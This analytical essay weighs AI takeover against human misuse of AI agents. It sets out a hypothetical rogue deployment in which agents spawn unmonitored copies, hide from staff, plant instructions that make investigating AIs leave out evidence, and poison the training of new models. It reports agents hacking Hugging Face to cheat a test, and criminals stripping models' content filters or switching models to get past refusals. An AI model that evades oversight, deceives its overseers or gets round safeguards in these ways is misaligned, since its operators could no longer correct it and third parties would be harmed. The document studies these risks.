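The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which combines two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about the digits of pi. This is the usual answer to Franzen's hope that a very intelligent AI would value humanity. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some things raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals,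 better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

He adds that an agent has this reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future, and that it may have little use for more intelligence if it can rely on expert advice. It may also have little use for expansion if resources are hard to gather or equally strong rivals already hold them. The thesis applies best to a system with no serious opposition, and no existing agent is in that position.

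OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps lying around, although neither was rewarded for touching them. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary case of learning that resources are useful. He adds that the setting was very simple and that it isn't clear how much planning the players did.

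### Many copies of one model

If a company runs millions of copies of one model, as Amodei expects, any fault in the model will be in every copy until somebody finds it. Because they share the fault, a copy that sees another misbehaving may be more inclined to join in than to report it.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Dwarkesh Patel compares a crowd of agents built on the same model to many copies of one person. People check one another partly because they grow up separately. Agents that share a model and work from similar instructions lack that independence, so if one joins a conspiracy, the others probably will too. His guest Ajeya Cotra, who studies loss of control at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees that one copy's behaviour is strong evidence about the rest. She thinks the same would be true of 1,200 copies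 of one human in 1,200 rooms.

Holden Karnofsky also argues, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AI systems no cleverer than skilled people could take over if there were enough of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computers used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the United States armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent computers to run more copies.

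Karnofsky compares the AI systems to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems are hostile and able to coordinate, so he calculates only whether they could win and leaves the question of motive for later. The figure would be smaller for agents that need a lot of computing power to run.

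### An opponent that adapts

Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up. A system with a reason to avoid correction would look for ways round each new defence. Training it against the behaviour that a defence catches could make matters worse, for example by teaching it which lies its developer can detect.

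Human criminals adapt too, so this alone doesn't make takeover likelier than misuse. But human criminals rarely get to run the investigation into their own crimes, while AI companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI. When Cotra and her colleagues investigated an incident at OpenAI, they relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models to read the agents' records. Cotra says they had no protection against that model lying to them or deliberately doing poor work.

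Carlsmith expects weaker systems to give some warning, by lying clumsily or trying to gain resources in plain view. More capable systems would be better at recognising when they were likely to get caught, so a fall in incidents could mean either that training had improved or that the systems had become more careful. He still thinks people might well correct such systems in time.

### Why takeover might come first

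A company uses its newest model internally before any customer can. Patel says that when he recorded the interview, the developer of the best model on sale had been using it internally since February, about six months earlier. This delay weakens the argument that misuse will come first, which relies on attackers getting hold of a dangerous system soon after one exists.

Much of a model's work inside an AI company is AI research, which companies are handing over to agents as fast as they can. An agent there works near a huge pool of computers that could run its copies, while one on a stranger's laptop would have to find some. Cotra thinks the agent inside the company might need only an employee's credentials to start a deployment on those computers. It will also help build models more capable than itself.

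For these reasons, Cotra is much more worried about the newest models inside companies than about open-weight ones. She accepts that open-weight models could one day give everyone expert-level help with virology. She expects them to match many of today's most frightening abilities within a couple of years, but she also expects the companies' own models to be far ahead again by then.

This head start matters more if AI systems become able to take over soon after they become able to guide a mass killing. If the gap is only a few months, six months of private use could decide which catastrophe comes first. If it is several years, attackers will have capable enough models long before takeover is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind. If so, the head start is shorter than Cotra supposes.

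### From a hidden deployment to hard power

Cotra helped investigate an attack in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, in August 2026, she described how a later group of agents might end up in control.

An autonomous takeover could begin with something as petty as cheating on a task. Suppose a company gives some agents a task that they can't complete honestly, and they find a way to start more agents, with monitoring turned off and instructions to help the first group cheat. The new group, which no human launched, is a rogue deployment. Cotra imagines a hundred, a thousand or perhaps ten thousand agents, using too little of the company's computing power to attract attention.

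The deployment then has to stay hidden. Its agents could read the staff's internal messages for signs of suspicion and reduce their activity when someone seemed to notice. They could also plant instructions for the AI systems that staff use to investigate, so that those systems left the worst evidence out of their reports.

The rogue agents could then try to recruit new models, which Cotra says companies now train every few weeks. They could send each one instructions for joining them. With deeper access to the company's systems, they could alter its training data to make it loyal to the group. Each new generation would be better at concealing and enlarging the deployment.

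Meanwhile, the company's staff keep handing over work voluntarily. As agents take over more of the research, security and daily operations, the hidden group could gain control of the company and the AI systems it develops, while the staff believe they are still in charge.

The last step is gaining hard power. Cotra expects governments and armed forces to depend increasingly on these companies' models, and to use AI strategists, drones and eventually robots to keep up with their rivals. A group that controlled the models could then control the weapons.

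Cotra thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to set up a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company unless security improves dramatically. She can't rule out that they already can. Such a deployment would be only the beginning of this path, and she doesn't predict that agents will set one up or take over by the end of those six months, around February 2027. She is very uncertain about when AI will outperform human experts across the board.

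The least certain part of the path is the change of purpose. A group of agents that wants to pass a test has no obvious reason to spend years afterwards recruiting future models. Cotra suggests that a kind of natural selection could explain the change. Agents in a rogue deployment would pass instructions and messages to one another, and those that helped the deployment continue would tend to survive. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about many generations of models. She concedes that slower progress would give people more chances to notice, but doubts that doubling the time would ensure they did.

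The early steps of a takeover don't have to kill anyone. So even if a rogue deployment began before any misuse catastrophe, a human attacker could still cause the first mass deaths while the deployment was growing.

### Modest goals

Sharadin, a philosopher, disputes that most goals call for extreme power. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that an action can promote a goal only in comparison with some alternative. On the version of this view that uses probabilities, taking extreme resources instead of moderate ones promotes a goal G only if

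P(G | extreme resources) > P(G | moderate resources).

Almost any agent would do better with enormous resources than with none, but this matters only if those are the only two options. Enormous resources often add nothing over moderate ones. Sharadin, for example, is as likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum at the corner shop with one dollar as with a million.

Bostrom had considered a similar case, an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to recount them and then check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent might keep checking forever if it had nothing better to do and no reason to save resources.

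Taking resources from people is risky because they may fight back. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of finishing its job with the resources it has. Seizing power could add at most one percentage point, so a 5% risk of being caught and switched off first means the attempt would lower its chance of success. Now suppose the job is nearly impossible by honest means, with a 1% chance of success, and that seizing power would make it easy. The same attempt would raise the chance of success to 95%, even if the job is just as modest. Cotra's path begins with a task of this kind.

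Many companies want their agents to make money or gain an advantage over competitors, and more resources usually help with that. Sharadin's argument therefore seems right about goals in general, but less reassuring about the goals agents are likely to receive.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence, the claim that power is a common means to many ends. But it argues that the claim may predict little about an agent whose final goals are unknown, because the agent's options can't always be ranked by power. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If this is right, instrumental convergence is a poor guide to most present-day agents but a better guide to the systems that would be most dangerous.

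Another philosophical objection applies to only one of the means on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals, arguing that giving up a goal is not the same as pursuing it badly. If the argument is right, it is easier to hope that an agent would let its developer correct a faulty goal, but the agent would still have a use for money and computers.

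### Habits instead of a goal

The chess robot evaluates everything by a single goal. A language model is trained on an enormous range of writing and then on many kinds of task, so the result may be more like a bundle of habits, each of which appears in certain circumstances. A model might be helpful in one conversation and cheat in another without having a common aim in both. If so, it may have no hidden goal that gaining power would help it achieve.

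Carlsmith's argument needs an AI system that plans towards objectives using a reasonable picture of the world, and that does so harmfully in at least some of the situations it meets. He deliberately avoids assuming that the system maximises a single quantity. People fit his description, and few of them have one overriding goal.

The habits agents learn in training could also be dangerous. Training rewards agents for persisting with difficult tasks, and Cotra suggests that completing tasks may have shaped them much as survival shaped humans during evolution. An agent with a strong habit of getting around obstacles might treat a security system as another obstacle. She thinks describing agents as having goals helps predict what they will do, much as people speak of what a corporation wants, although the goals may be very unlike human ones.

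The objection still has some force. A habit can explain why an agent breaks into a computer once, but a takeover lasting months or years would need many agents to keep working in the same direction. In Cotra's rogue deployment, shared instructions and selection are meant to keep them doing so. The objection therefore weakens the image of the chess robot more than her account, though it makes both less certain.

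### Capability without reliability

Agents can do difficult things once without being able to do them reliably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) treats reliability as a separate property to measure. One of its measures is outcome consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.

Skorburg uses the gap between capability and reliability to argue against a sudden takeover. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete a 500-step plan less than 1% of the time.

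However, rogue agents could correct one another's mistakes. A large group can try several approaches at once and keep whatever works, as long as nobody notices the failures. Cotra adds that unreliability can help hide sabotage, because staff who are used to strange errors in an agent's work may not suspect that one was deliberate.

Cotra notes that one group of OpenAI's agents acted so conspicuously after gaining administrator access that the company's security staff soon shut them down. She suspects that the agents were careless because they were thinking about an automated scorer and hardly about people. The same models understand people well enough to give sensitive advice about a user's mother, so they might have hidden better if they had expected a human to be watching.

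Skorburg's objection is a better reason to expect misuse to come first than to think takeover unlikely in the long run.

### From computers to physical power

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could take over even though they have no bodies and people can cut the power to their data centres. They could earn money and recruit people through persuasion, payment, blackmail or a promise of good treatment after the takeover. Those people could rent servers and buy property in their own names, giving the systems a base that looked like an ordinary business. The systems might also fake the records of a company's own data centre to hide that they were no longer working for the company. Once they had a secure base, they could design weapons and build robots. Karnofsky offers these as examples of how a takeover might happen, not as a forecast.

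He also rejects the idea that competing AI systems would keep one another in check. That works if each system is loyal to its owner, but not if systems across the world have more in common with one another than with people and are willing to cooperate.

Cotra's route requires less conspiracy, because armed forces and factories would connect AI to physical equipment for their own reasons. It may also take longer. Patel thinks robots will certainly become widespread, but possibly not until the 2040s. Until then, a takeover would probably depend on many human accomplices, whom a criminal with capable agents may not need.

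## The case that the two dangers cannot be ranked separately

Some researchers think it is a mistake to estimate the dangers of misuse and takeover separately, as people who rank one above the other usually do. Work that makes AI systems less likely to take over can also make them more useful to a would-be tyrant, so lowering one risk may raise the other. A single catastrophe may also require both a malicious person and a misaligned AI system.

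### The alignment dilemma

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers an AGI that outperforms humans at practically all intellectual work and is powerful enough to dominate humanity. If its goals differ from those its designers intended, it has a reason to seize power, because power helps achieve almost any goal (instrumental convergence). If its goals match those of the people directing it, they can use it to subjugate everyone else. There is therefore a risk of catastrophe whether or not alignment succeeds.

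The second half of the dilemma draws on the philosopher Simon Friederich. An aligned AI system serves whoever directs it, like Amodei's obedient mercenaries. People with a near-monopoly on such systems might have, in a line Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote, "power that is far superior to that provided by any technology today". The first operators may be kind, but they could change or lose their position to somebody worse. Friederich expects misaligned AI to become less dangerous once researchers learn how to align it, but he expects obedient AI to stay dangerous for as long as it exists.

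*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next AI system and use it to gather power. Unlike a traditional coup, this might not need many conspirators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that AI loyal to a dictator could perform key functions of the state, and that automated armies could make coups more likely.

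An example with invented numbers shows how the dilemma affects a ranking. Suppose misaligned AGI has a 40% chance of taking over, and aligned AGI has a 20% chance of leading to catastrophic misuse. If researchers have a 50% chance of aligning AGI, the risk of takeover is 20% and the risk of misuse is 10%. If better research raises their chance to 80%, the risk of takeover falls to 8% and the risk of misuse rises to 16%. The total risk falls from 30% to 24%, so the research was worth doing, but misuse is now the likelier danger. On these assumptions, nobody can rank the two dangers without estimating how likely alignment is to succeed.

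This applies much less to the near future. Today's agents already follow instructions well enough for criminals to use them, so an attack that kills 50 people could happen before anyone solves alignment.

### A trade-off to be measured

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the dilemma is escapable. An AI system is always aligned with somebody's goals, and if it served every being whose interests matter morally, nobody would be left out for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to take over, but not enough for an operator to steer it through a long plan. Partial alignment could also do little to prevent takeover but still let somebody carry out one devastating attack. So alignment doesn't lead to misuse by definition, and whether it does in practice depends on the methods developers use.

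They think several influential methods probably do raise the risk. One is learning from feedback, which trains a model using scores from people or another model. This makes the model more helpful and honest, including when someone asks about a dangerous pathogen. Developers also train models to be harmless, but a little further training can undo that. Another method is representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activations and can make the model either more honest or more deceptive.

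A corrigible system lets people correct it, which also lets them replace good goals with bad ones. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) favours training powerful systems to be corrigible, but accepts that somebody could redirect such a system to serve "limited private interests". It therefore matters who may change the goals. A system that protected its own goals would be harder for a thief to redirect, but it would worry people who fear takeover.

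Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that robustness research need not raise the risk of misuse, because it aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs and gives nobody a new way to steer it. They also expect many social measures, such as slowing the race between developers or making them liable for harm, to reduce the risks of both misuse and takeover. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it lets more people misuse the model but makes it harder for a few people to monopolise AI.

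Researchers can measure parts of this trade-off. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained one on about 18,000 invented conversations and stories based on the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and a control on similar material about careful work, with no moral content. They then subtracted the control from the first add-on to isolate the effect of the values.

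In their main test model, the result raised the rate of resisting multi-turn attempts to coax out harmful answers by about 30 percentage points. It also almost eliminated a form of misalignment in simulated office work, where the model could leak embarrassing information to achieve its goal or avoid being shut down. But the model's refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, and it became somewhat worse at coding and using tools.

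So one method can reduce both risks, at least in small models and on modest tests. But the control add-on made the model more compliant with harmful requests as well as harmless ones, which suggests that training for diligence alone can make misuse easier. Whoever runs the model can also turn the add-on down or off, so it could guard against misuse by a company's customers but not by the company itself.

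### When many people have obedient AI

One answer to Friederich is to make sure that nobody has a monopoly. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that this could be disastrous too:

1. The first AGIs will probably take orders. People who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole. Training a system to follow instructions also seems easier than giving it good values, and it lets developers correct mistakes.
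2. Nobody will stop others from building AGI. If progress is fairly gradual, an early AGI would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them and then keep watch for new ones. This could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not dare to try.
3. More and more people will therefore control AGIs that can improve themselves. An owner could tell one to hide, build automated factories and develop new weapons until it had one that worked. The first to attack would probably win.
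4. Eventually somebody will give that order, and the result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

The last step is partly arithmetic. If each owner independently has a 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance that at least one of five owners attacks is about 5% per year, or 40% over a decade. With a hundred owners, the chance is 63% in the first year.

One commenter replied that the second and third steps conflict. If the first attacker can defeat everyone and keep rivals from reappearing, a well-meaning early owner could do the same. Herd answered that this might be possible but bloody, so decent people could put it off until somebody worse acted. Another commenter doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology. This objection is more serious because the other owners would also have AGIs and could use them for defence. If the first attacker had no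 decisive advantage, an attack might still be terrible, but it wouldn't settle humanity's future.

Herd revised his second step two days after publishing the post. He now thought the danger was so obvious that the first groups to control AGI would probably try to stop its spread, even at great risk. He found none of the commenters' solutions workable. He concluded that humanity might survive with a handful of systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the systems came up with new ways to cooperate.

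His remaining hope was that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI would understand the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium. They would win over other governments by sharing the benefits of their system, and use the system to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Then they would work out how to give an AI good values and let it act independently, before somebody cruel gained control. Deliberately giving up human control in this way would remove the danger of a malicious owner, but if the values were wrong, the result could be much like the takeover that alignment was meant to prevent.

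### Catastrophes with more than one cause

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats misuse and misalignment as distinct mechanisms that can reinforce each other. One example would be a criminal's agent that keeps extorting hospitals after his arrest and then turns to sabotage he never intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes malicious use among the possible causes of an irreversible loss of control, and warns that some operators may deliberately deploy self-preserving systems.

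A chain of events can also begin with the AI, as in Karnofsky's account of AI systems that recruit people. Some recruits might want the harm to happen, while others might be couriers who don't know what they are carrying. Friederich describes a third possibility, in which a dictator gives an obedient AI more and more freedom to deal with threats and eventually can't take it back.

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a slower disaster with no criminal or dictator. Bob buys an AI system that will make his struggling business thrive, even though he suspects that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years. The systems eventually devote all the resources in the universe to keeping 21st-century businesses going. Only the AI systems value this outcome, but it happened because people like Bob knowingly accepted it. Grace concludes that the disaster needed both a human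 misuser and a misaligned AI. Bob is a misuser only in a loose sense, though, because he tolerates the harm rather than directing it.

Researchers draw the boundary between misuse and loss of control in different places. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, consider only cases where no human intended the loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes loss of control caused by people deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divides AI systems that actively undermine control into those that somebody designed or instructed to do so and those that do so for other reasons.

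The ranking can depend on whether a catastrophe that needs both misuse and misalignment is counted under one or the other. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a catastrophe that needs only misuse, a 6% chance of one that needs only misalignment, and a 5% chance of one that needs both, with no overlap between them. Misuse is likelier, at 9% to 6%, if the mixed cases count as misuse, but misalignment is likelier, at 11% to 4%, if they count as misalignment.

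| How the mixed cases count | Misuse | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| As misuse | 9% | 6% |
| As takeover | 4% | 11% |
| As both | 9% | 11% |
| As neither | 4% | 6% |

The chance of some catastrophe is 15% under every rule. Counting mixed cases on both sides makes the most sense for working out what a precaution is worth, because removing either cause would prevent them. Perfect protection against misuse would then reduce the risk by 9 percentage points, and perfect alignment would reduce it by 11. Adding these figures would overstate the total because both include the mixed cases.

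A case counts as both human misuse and AI takeover only if it needed both causes. An AI system that can hire unwitting couriers doesn't depend on any particular malicious person, so a takeover with human helpers will usually still count only as a takeover.

Victims of an attack by an AI agent may not know whether a person directed it or the agent acted on its own. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the target sees the agent's actions, while the company that supplies the model has the records linking the agent to an account. Hugging Face detected and contained the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source. The source became clear only when the two companies' investigations connected. Until then, an accident during a company's test could have looked like a criminal's work.

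### Whether a ranking is of any use

In a forum debate over the claim that controlled AI is just as lethal as misaligned AI, one participant argued that ranking the two is pointless when either could cause extinction. Humanity wouldn't get a second chance to divide its attention better, so it matters only whether each danger is significant. In this participant's view, preventing misuse won't save anyone if alignment is hard, but misuse becomes important if alignment is easy. The claim's defender replied that it was never meant to compare the risks. People might accept some risk from misaligned AI in return for benefits to everyone, but they would judge the technology differently if it was likely to kill them even when it worked as designed.

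The objection is right that one danger doesn't become acceptable because another is larger, which was also Marcus's point in comparing sepsis and cancer. But the argument about second chances doesn't cover smaller catastrophes. An attack that killed a thousand people would far exceed the threshold in California's law, and governments could still learn from it before the next one.

Even for extinction, somebody has to divide a limited staff and budget between the two dangers. Suppose a year's work could reduce the risk of takeover from 10% to 9%, or the risk of misuse from 5% to 3%. The year would be better spent on misuse, although takeover is twice as likely. A ranking by probability doesn't settle how to divide the effort, but nobody could estimate how much risk the work would remove without some idea of each probability.

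Uuk and colleagues advise regulators with limited resources to take loss of control seriously without diverting effort from risks with stronger evidence. They also warn against demanding the same standard of evidence for every risk, because loss of control may look less well supported than dangers with simpler causes even when it is just as serious. Regulators do not always have to choose, since some work, such as testing whether a model can persuade people or copy itself to other computers, is useful against both dangers.

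The order in which the dangers arrive also matters, because their early signs appear in different places. Someone who expects misuse first would look for customers seeking help with weapons and for dangerous new abilities in open-weight models, while someone who expects takeover first would watch the agents working inside AI companies. A government that can afford to build a monitoring system for only one danger this year has to guess which will come first, even if it plans to build the other system next year.

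## How far agents make up for missing skill in computer crime

Computer crime is the best test of whether an agent can replace skill, patience and accomplices, because software can carry out the whole crime. By December 2026, security companies had described about ten campaigns in which criminals used agents, most of them from that summer and autumn.

Researchers know a surprising amount about these campaigns because many of the criminals left their servers or control panels open to anyone on the internet. The researchers could read the logs, which sometimes included the exact words a criminal had typed. This biases the evidence, because it mostly leaves out criminals who lock their servers, and they may well use agents more skilfully. Many of the researchers also work for companies that sell protection against hackers, so their measurements deserve more trust than the language they use to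 describe the threat.

### The 2025 cases

In June 2025 Anthropic identified a criminal who was using its Claude models to break into organisations, a practice it called "vibe hacking". Anthropic later wrote that people were still directing the work closely. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a more automated campaign that the company found the same year. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state ran groups of agents built on its coding tool, Claude Code. The agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, faster than any human team could have.

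The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into only a few, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a sceptical commentary on the case. This may be partly because the agents often reported successes that had never happened.

These hackers had state backing, so the campaign showed only that agents could save experts a lot of work. Anthropic also warned that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The campaigns of 2026 test that warning.

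### One operator and 1,200 websites

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the most prolific of the 2026 campaigns by searching the internet for open Cairn control panels. Cairn is an open-source program that coordinates groups of agents. A user gives it a starting point and a goal, and the agents work towards the goal in cycles, posting what they find to a shared board where the user can also leave hints. Cairn's author has said they did not design it for hacking.

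More than 20 of the panels looked malicious, and one Chinese-speaking operator was much more active than the rest. Reuters identified this operator's victims by studying the same panels, and Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reprints the Reuters account. The operator began on 25 September 2026 with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and outlined some preferred tactics.

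By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the operator had spent roughly $5,000 on AI models, apparently a mixture of Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is about $50 per success, or $4 per attempt.

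At 23 hours each, a hundred successes amount to 2,300 hours of work. The agents took three weeks, whereas one person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year for the successes alone, without counting the 1,100 or so failures.

The proven harm is much smaller than the list of victims suggests. Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Cummins was investigating a site that a supplier runs for it. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents had taken in total.

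About one attempt in twelve succeeded. The spies of 2025 did about as well, probably against harder targets, so this campaign is only weak evidence that agents had become better at breaking into any particular site. The larger change may be in price and volume, because a criminal who pays $4 an attempt can afford eleven failures for every success.

### How expert the operator was

Some of the break-ins impressed Fagerland, who has worked in computer security for nearly three decades. In one, the agents found no vulnerabilities in a large company's main application, so they looked for related systems and got in after hours of trial and error. He told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", a script kiddie being a novice who runs other people's tools without understanding them. But the agents did almost all of the hacking, so its quality shows very little about what the operator could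 do alone.

The length of the instructions also doesn't show how skilled the user was. A 100-character prompt could come from a beginner with nothing to add or from an experienced person who knows exactly what to ask for.

The way the campaign was organised reveals more about the skill of whoever ran it. Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) traces what appears to be the same operation to 14 panels and more than 1,100 separate attack projects. An automated system seems to have supplied many of the tasks. One typical task came with a list of shops in the four countries, filtered by traffic and checked by software to confirm that each accepted orders. The aim was apparently to gain lasting access to the shops' payment systems and make money from it later. Whoever set this up understood online crime as a business and could automate a long process, or at least get an agent to do so.

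But the panels had no password, which suggests the operator was not a careful professional. Fagerland refers to the operator as a group, while Reuters describes a single hacker, so the number of people involved is also uncertain.

The agents probably gave the labour of a large team to someone who was already a fairly capable criminal. That is still a lot of uplift, since nobody could have attacked 1,200 sites by hand in three weeks, but it is mostly an increase in the quantity of work. Nobody knows whether the same person could have broken into the harder sites without help.

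### A novice, a card thief and a lone operator in Taiwan

A better example of a beginner appeared four months earlier. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a man who breached 14 companies with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agents did all the legwork and made him much better at breaking in, but he was still not a competent criminal and left serious flaws in his own work.

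That gap protects the public from thieves more than from killers. A thief who makes mistakes may go to prison before he can spend the money, which may deter other thieves. Someone who wants to commit one terrible attack and doesn't mind being caught has less need to be careful.

A more knowledgeable operator stole more than 600,000 payment card records in a theft that began to come to light in September 2026. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reconstructed it for the security company Gambit from the thief's server. The thief used three agent programs. One looked for weaknesses, Cairn carried out the attacks, and Hermes launched jobs and coordinated the rest. They did almost everything unattended, and successful break-ins usually took them less than a day.

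Sela's logs show that the thief left the work to the agents but could tell when they were doing it badly. Over 260 sessions, the thief typed 1,951 prompts to Hermes, only a few for each target. Some could have come from anyone, such as "is there anything worth doing here?" Others used technical terms, suggested what to try next, or corrected the placement of malicious code. The thief had also given Hermes a skill file for removing its own content filters, and had switched to an older Claude model when newer ones refused.

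Sela estimates that the operation cost between $12,000 and $18,000 over about seven weeks. The thief's accounts show that each completed scan of a target cost about $25 on average, with a range of $3 to $79. The 600,000 unexpired cards came from two companies, so even on the highest estimate the thief paid about three cents a card. About 488,000 of the cards belonged to Americans, according to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026). In one break-in, an agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data. This was probably an accident by the agent during a deliberate crime, because the thief could not steal new card payments from a shop that had stopped working.

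Claims Journal reports 25 victim companies, while Sela reports at least 27. Sela's figure is the better one because it comes directly from the investigation. It covers only the six days from 10 to 15 September and includes companies that the agents compromised "to varying degrees", so a slightly earlier or stricter count could easily give 25. Sela thinks the campaign hit at least tens of other companies from July onwards, so neither number is the total.

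A similar theft followed in November. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that an operator used agents to target 26 payment and affiliate companies in nine days. Three of the companies lost card data. Only 400,250 of the stolen cards were still valid, and SOCRadar, the company that discovered the theft, had not seen any of them for sale.

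The last main case is closer to the kind of attack that could cost lives. In November 2026 Acronis' *BOSSAI* described one person in Taiwan who ran 12 agents against hundreds of organisations, including emergency services, banks, universities and military systems, in eleven countries. Some agents maintained the equipment and others looked for weaknesses or attacked, though their roles overlapped. Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services providers, and the theft of medical and personal data.

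This person had experience building agent systems, and Acronis compares the arrangement to what many professionals try to build for their ordinary jobs. It worked less well than its design suggests because commercial models helped to set up the equipment but refused to attack anyone. Some replies included requests for proof that the work was legal. Several Chinese models also refused, and their replies included lectures on computer crime law. The operator had to use weaker models, run on local machines, that had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse.

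Those models made frequent mistakes and produced more data than one person could read. The operator had also told the agents to keep working without interrupting. Left alone, they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their assignment.

| Campaign | Evident skill of the operator | Instructions | Done by agents alone | Reach, cost and proven harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, June 2026 | Low | Vague prompts | The legwork | 14 companies breached |
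| Card theft, July to September 2026 | Could follow and correct the agents' work | 1,951 short prompts to the coordinating agent | Almost the whole attack | At least 27 companies in six days, at about $25 a target; more than 600,000 cards stolen |
| Online shops, September and October 2026 | Good at automation, careless about secrecy | Fewer than 100 Chinese characters | Almost the whole attack | More than 100 companies, at about $50 a success; extent of data theft unknown |
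| Taiwan operator, reported November 2026 | Good at building agent systems | To work without disturbing the operator | Much of the searching and attacking, with many errors | Hundreds of targets; medical and personal data stolen |

### What the person still contributes

Of the four operators, only the novice clearly lacked the skills for computer crime. The others knew how to assemble the tools, choose profitable victims, get past refusals or recognise bad work. These tasks take some expertise, though less than breaking into a well-defended company.

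In some other cases from 2026, people did more of the work themselves. In July, Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who sent orders to a DeepSeek agent through Telegram. The agent found targets, collected tools and started attacks by itself, but the damage Unit 42 could confirm came from the hacker's manual work. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) describes a gang that used a coding agent to attack organisations only after the gang had a password or another way in.

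Attackers working at the same time also differ greatly in how much they leave to agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three operations that the security company TrendAI studied. In the first, a platform with 44 agents handled everything from the search for weaknesses to the final reports, and it tested at least 19 organisations in a short period. In the second, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan and make tools. The third operator was experienced, ran at least six campaigns between January and October, and used AI only to write tools and scripts. So an expert may find agents useful without letting them carry out the whole crime.

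TrendAI's researchers concluded that AI had given attackers a larger workforce, although "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Most of the evidence fits this. Agents have been very good at checking thousands of systems for weaknesses on behalf of people who could already recognise one. The break-in that impressed Fagerland is an exception because it took ingenuity as well as labour. Agents are therefore probably supplying some skill too, at least in the best cases.

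Attackers will also find it easier to borrow the skill they still need. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from a security centre at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin RSOC), describes the hacker in the Telegram case as an opportunist in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. He built his system from a permissive model, an open-source agent program and attack code that others had published. Once somebody has packaged these parts, the next user needs less knowledge to run them. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reports that by November attackers were using Cairn to breach targets more sensitive than shops.

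These cases don't measure uplift, because they have no comparison group of similar people working without agents. Security companies also rarely notice beginners who tried an agent and failed. One novice who breached 14 companies proves that a beginner can succeed with an agent, but we can't tell from his case how often beginners do.

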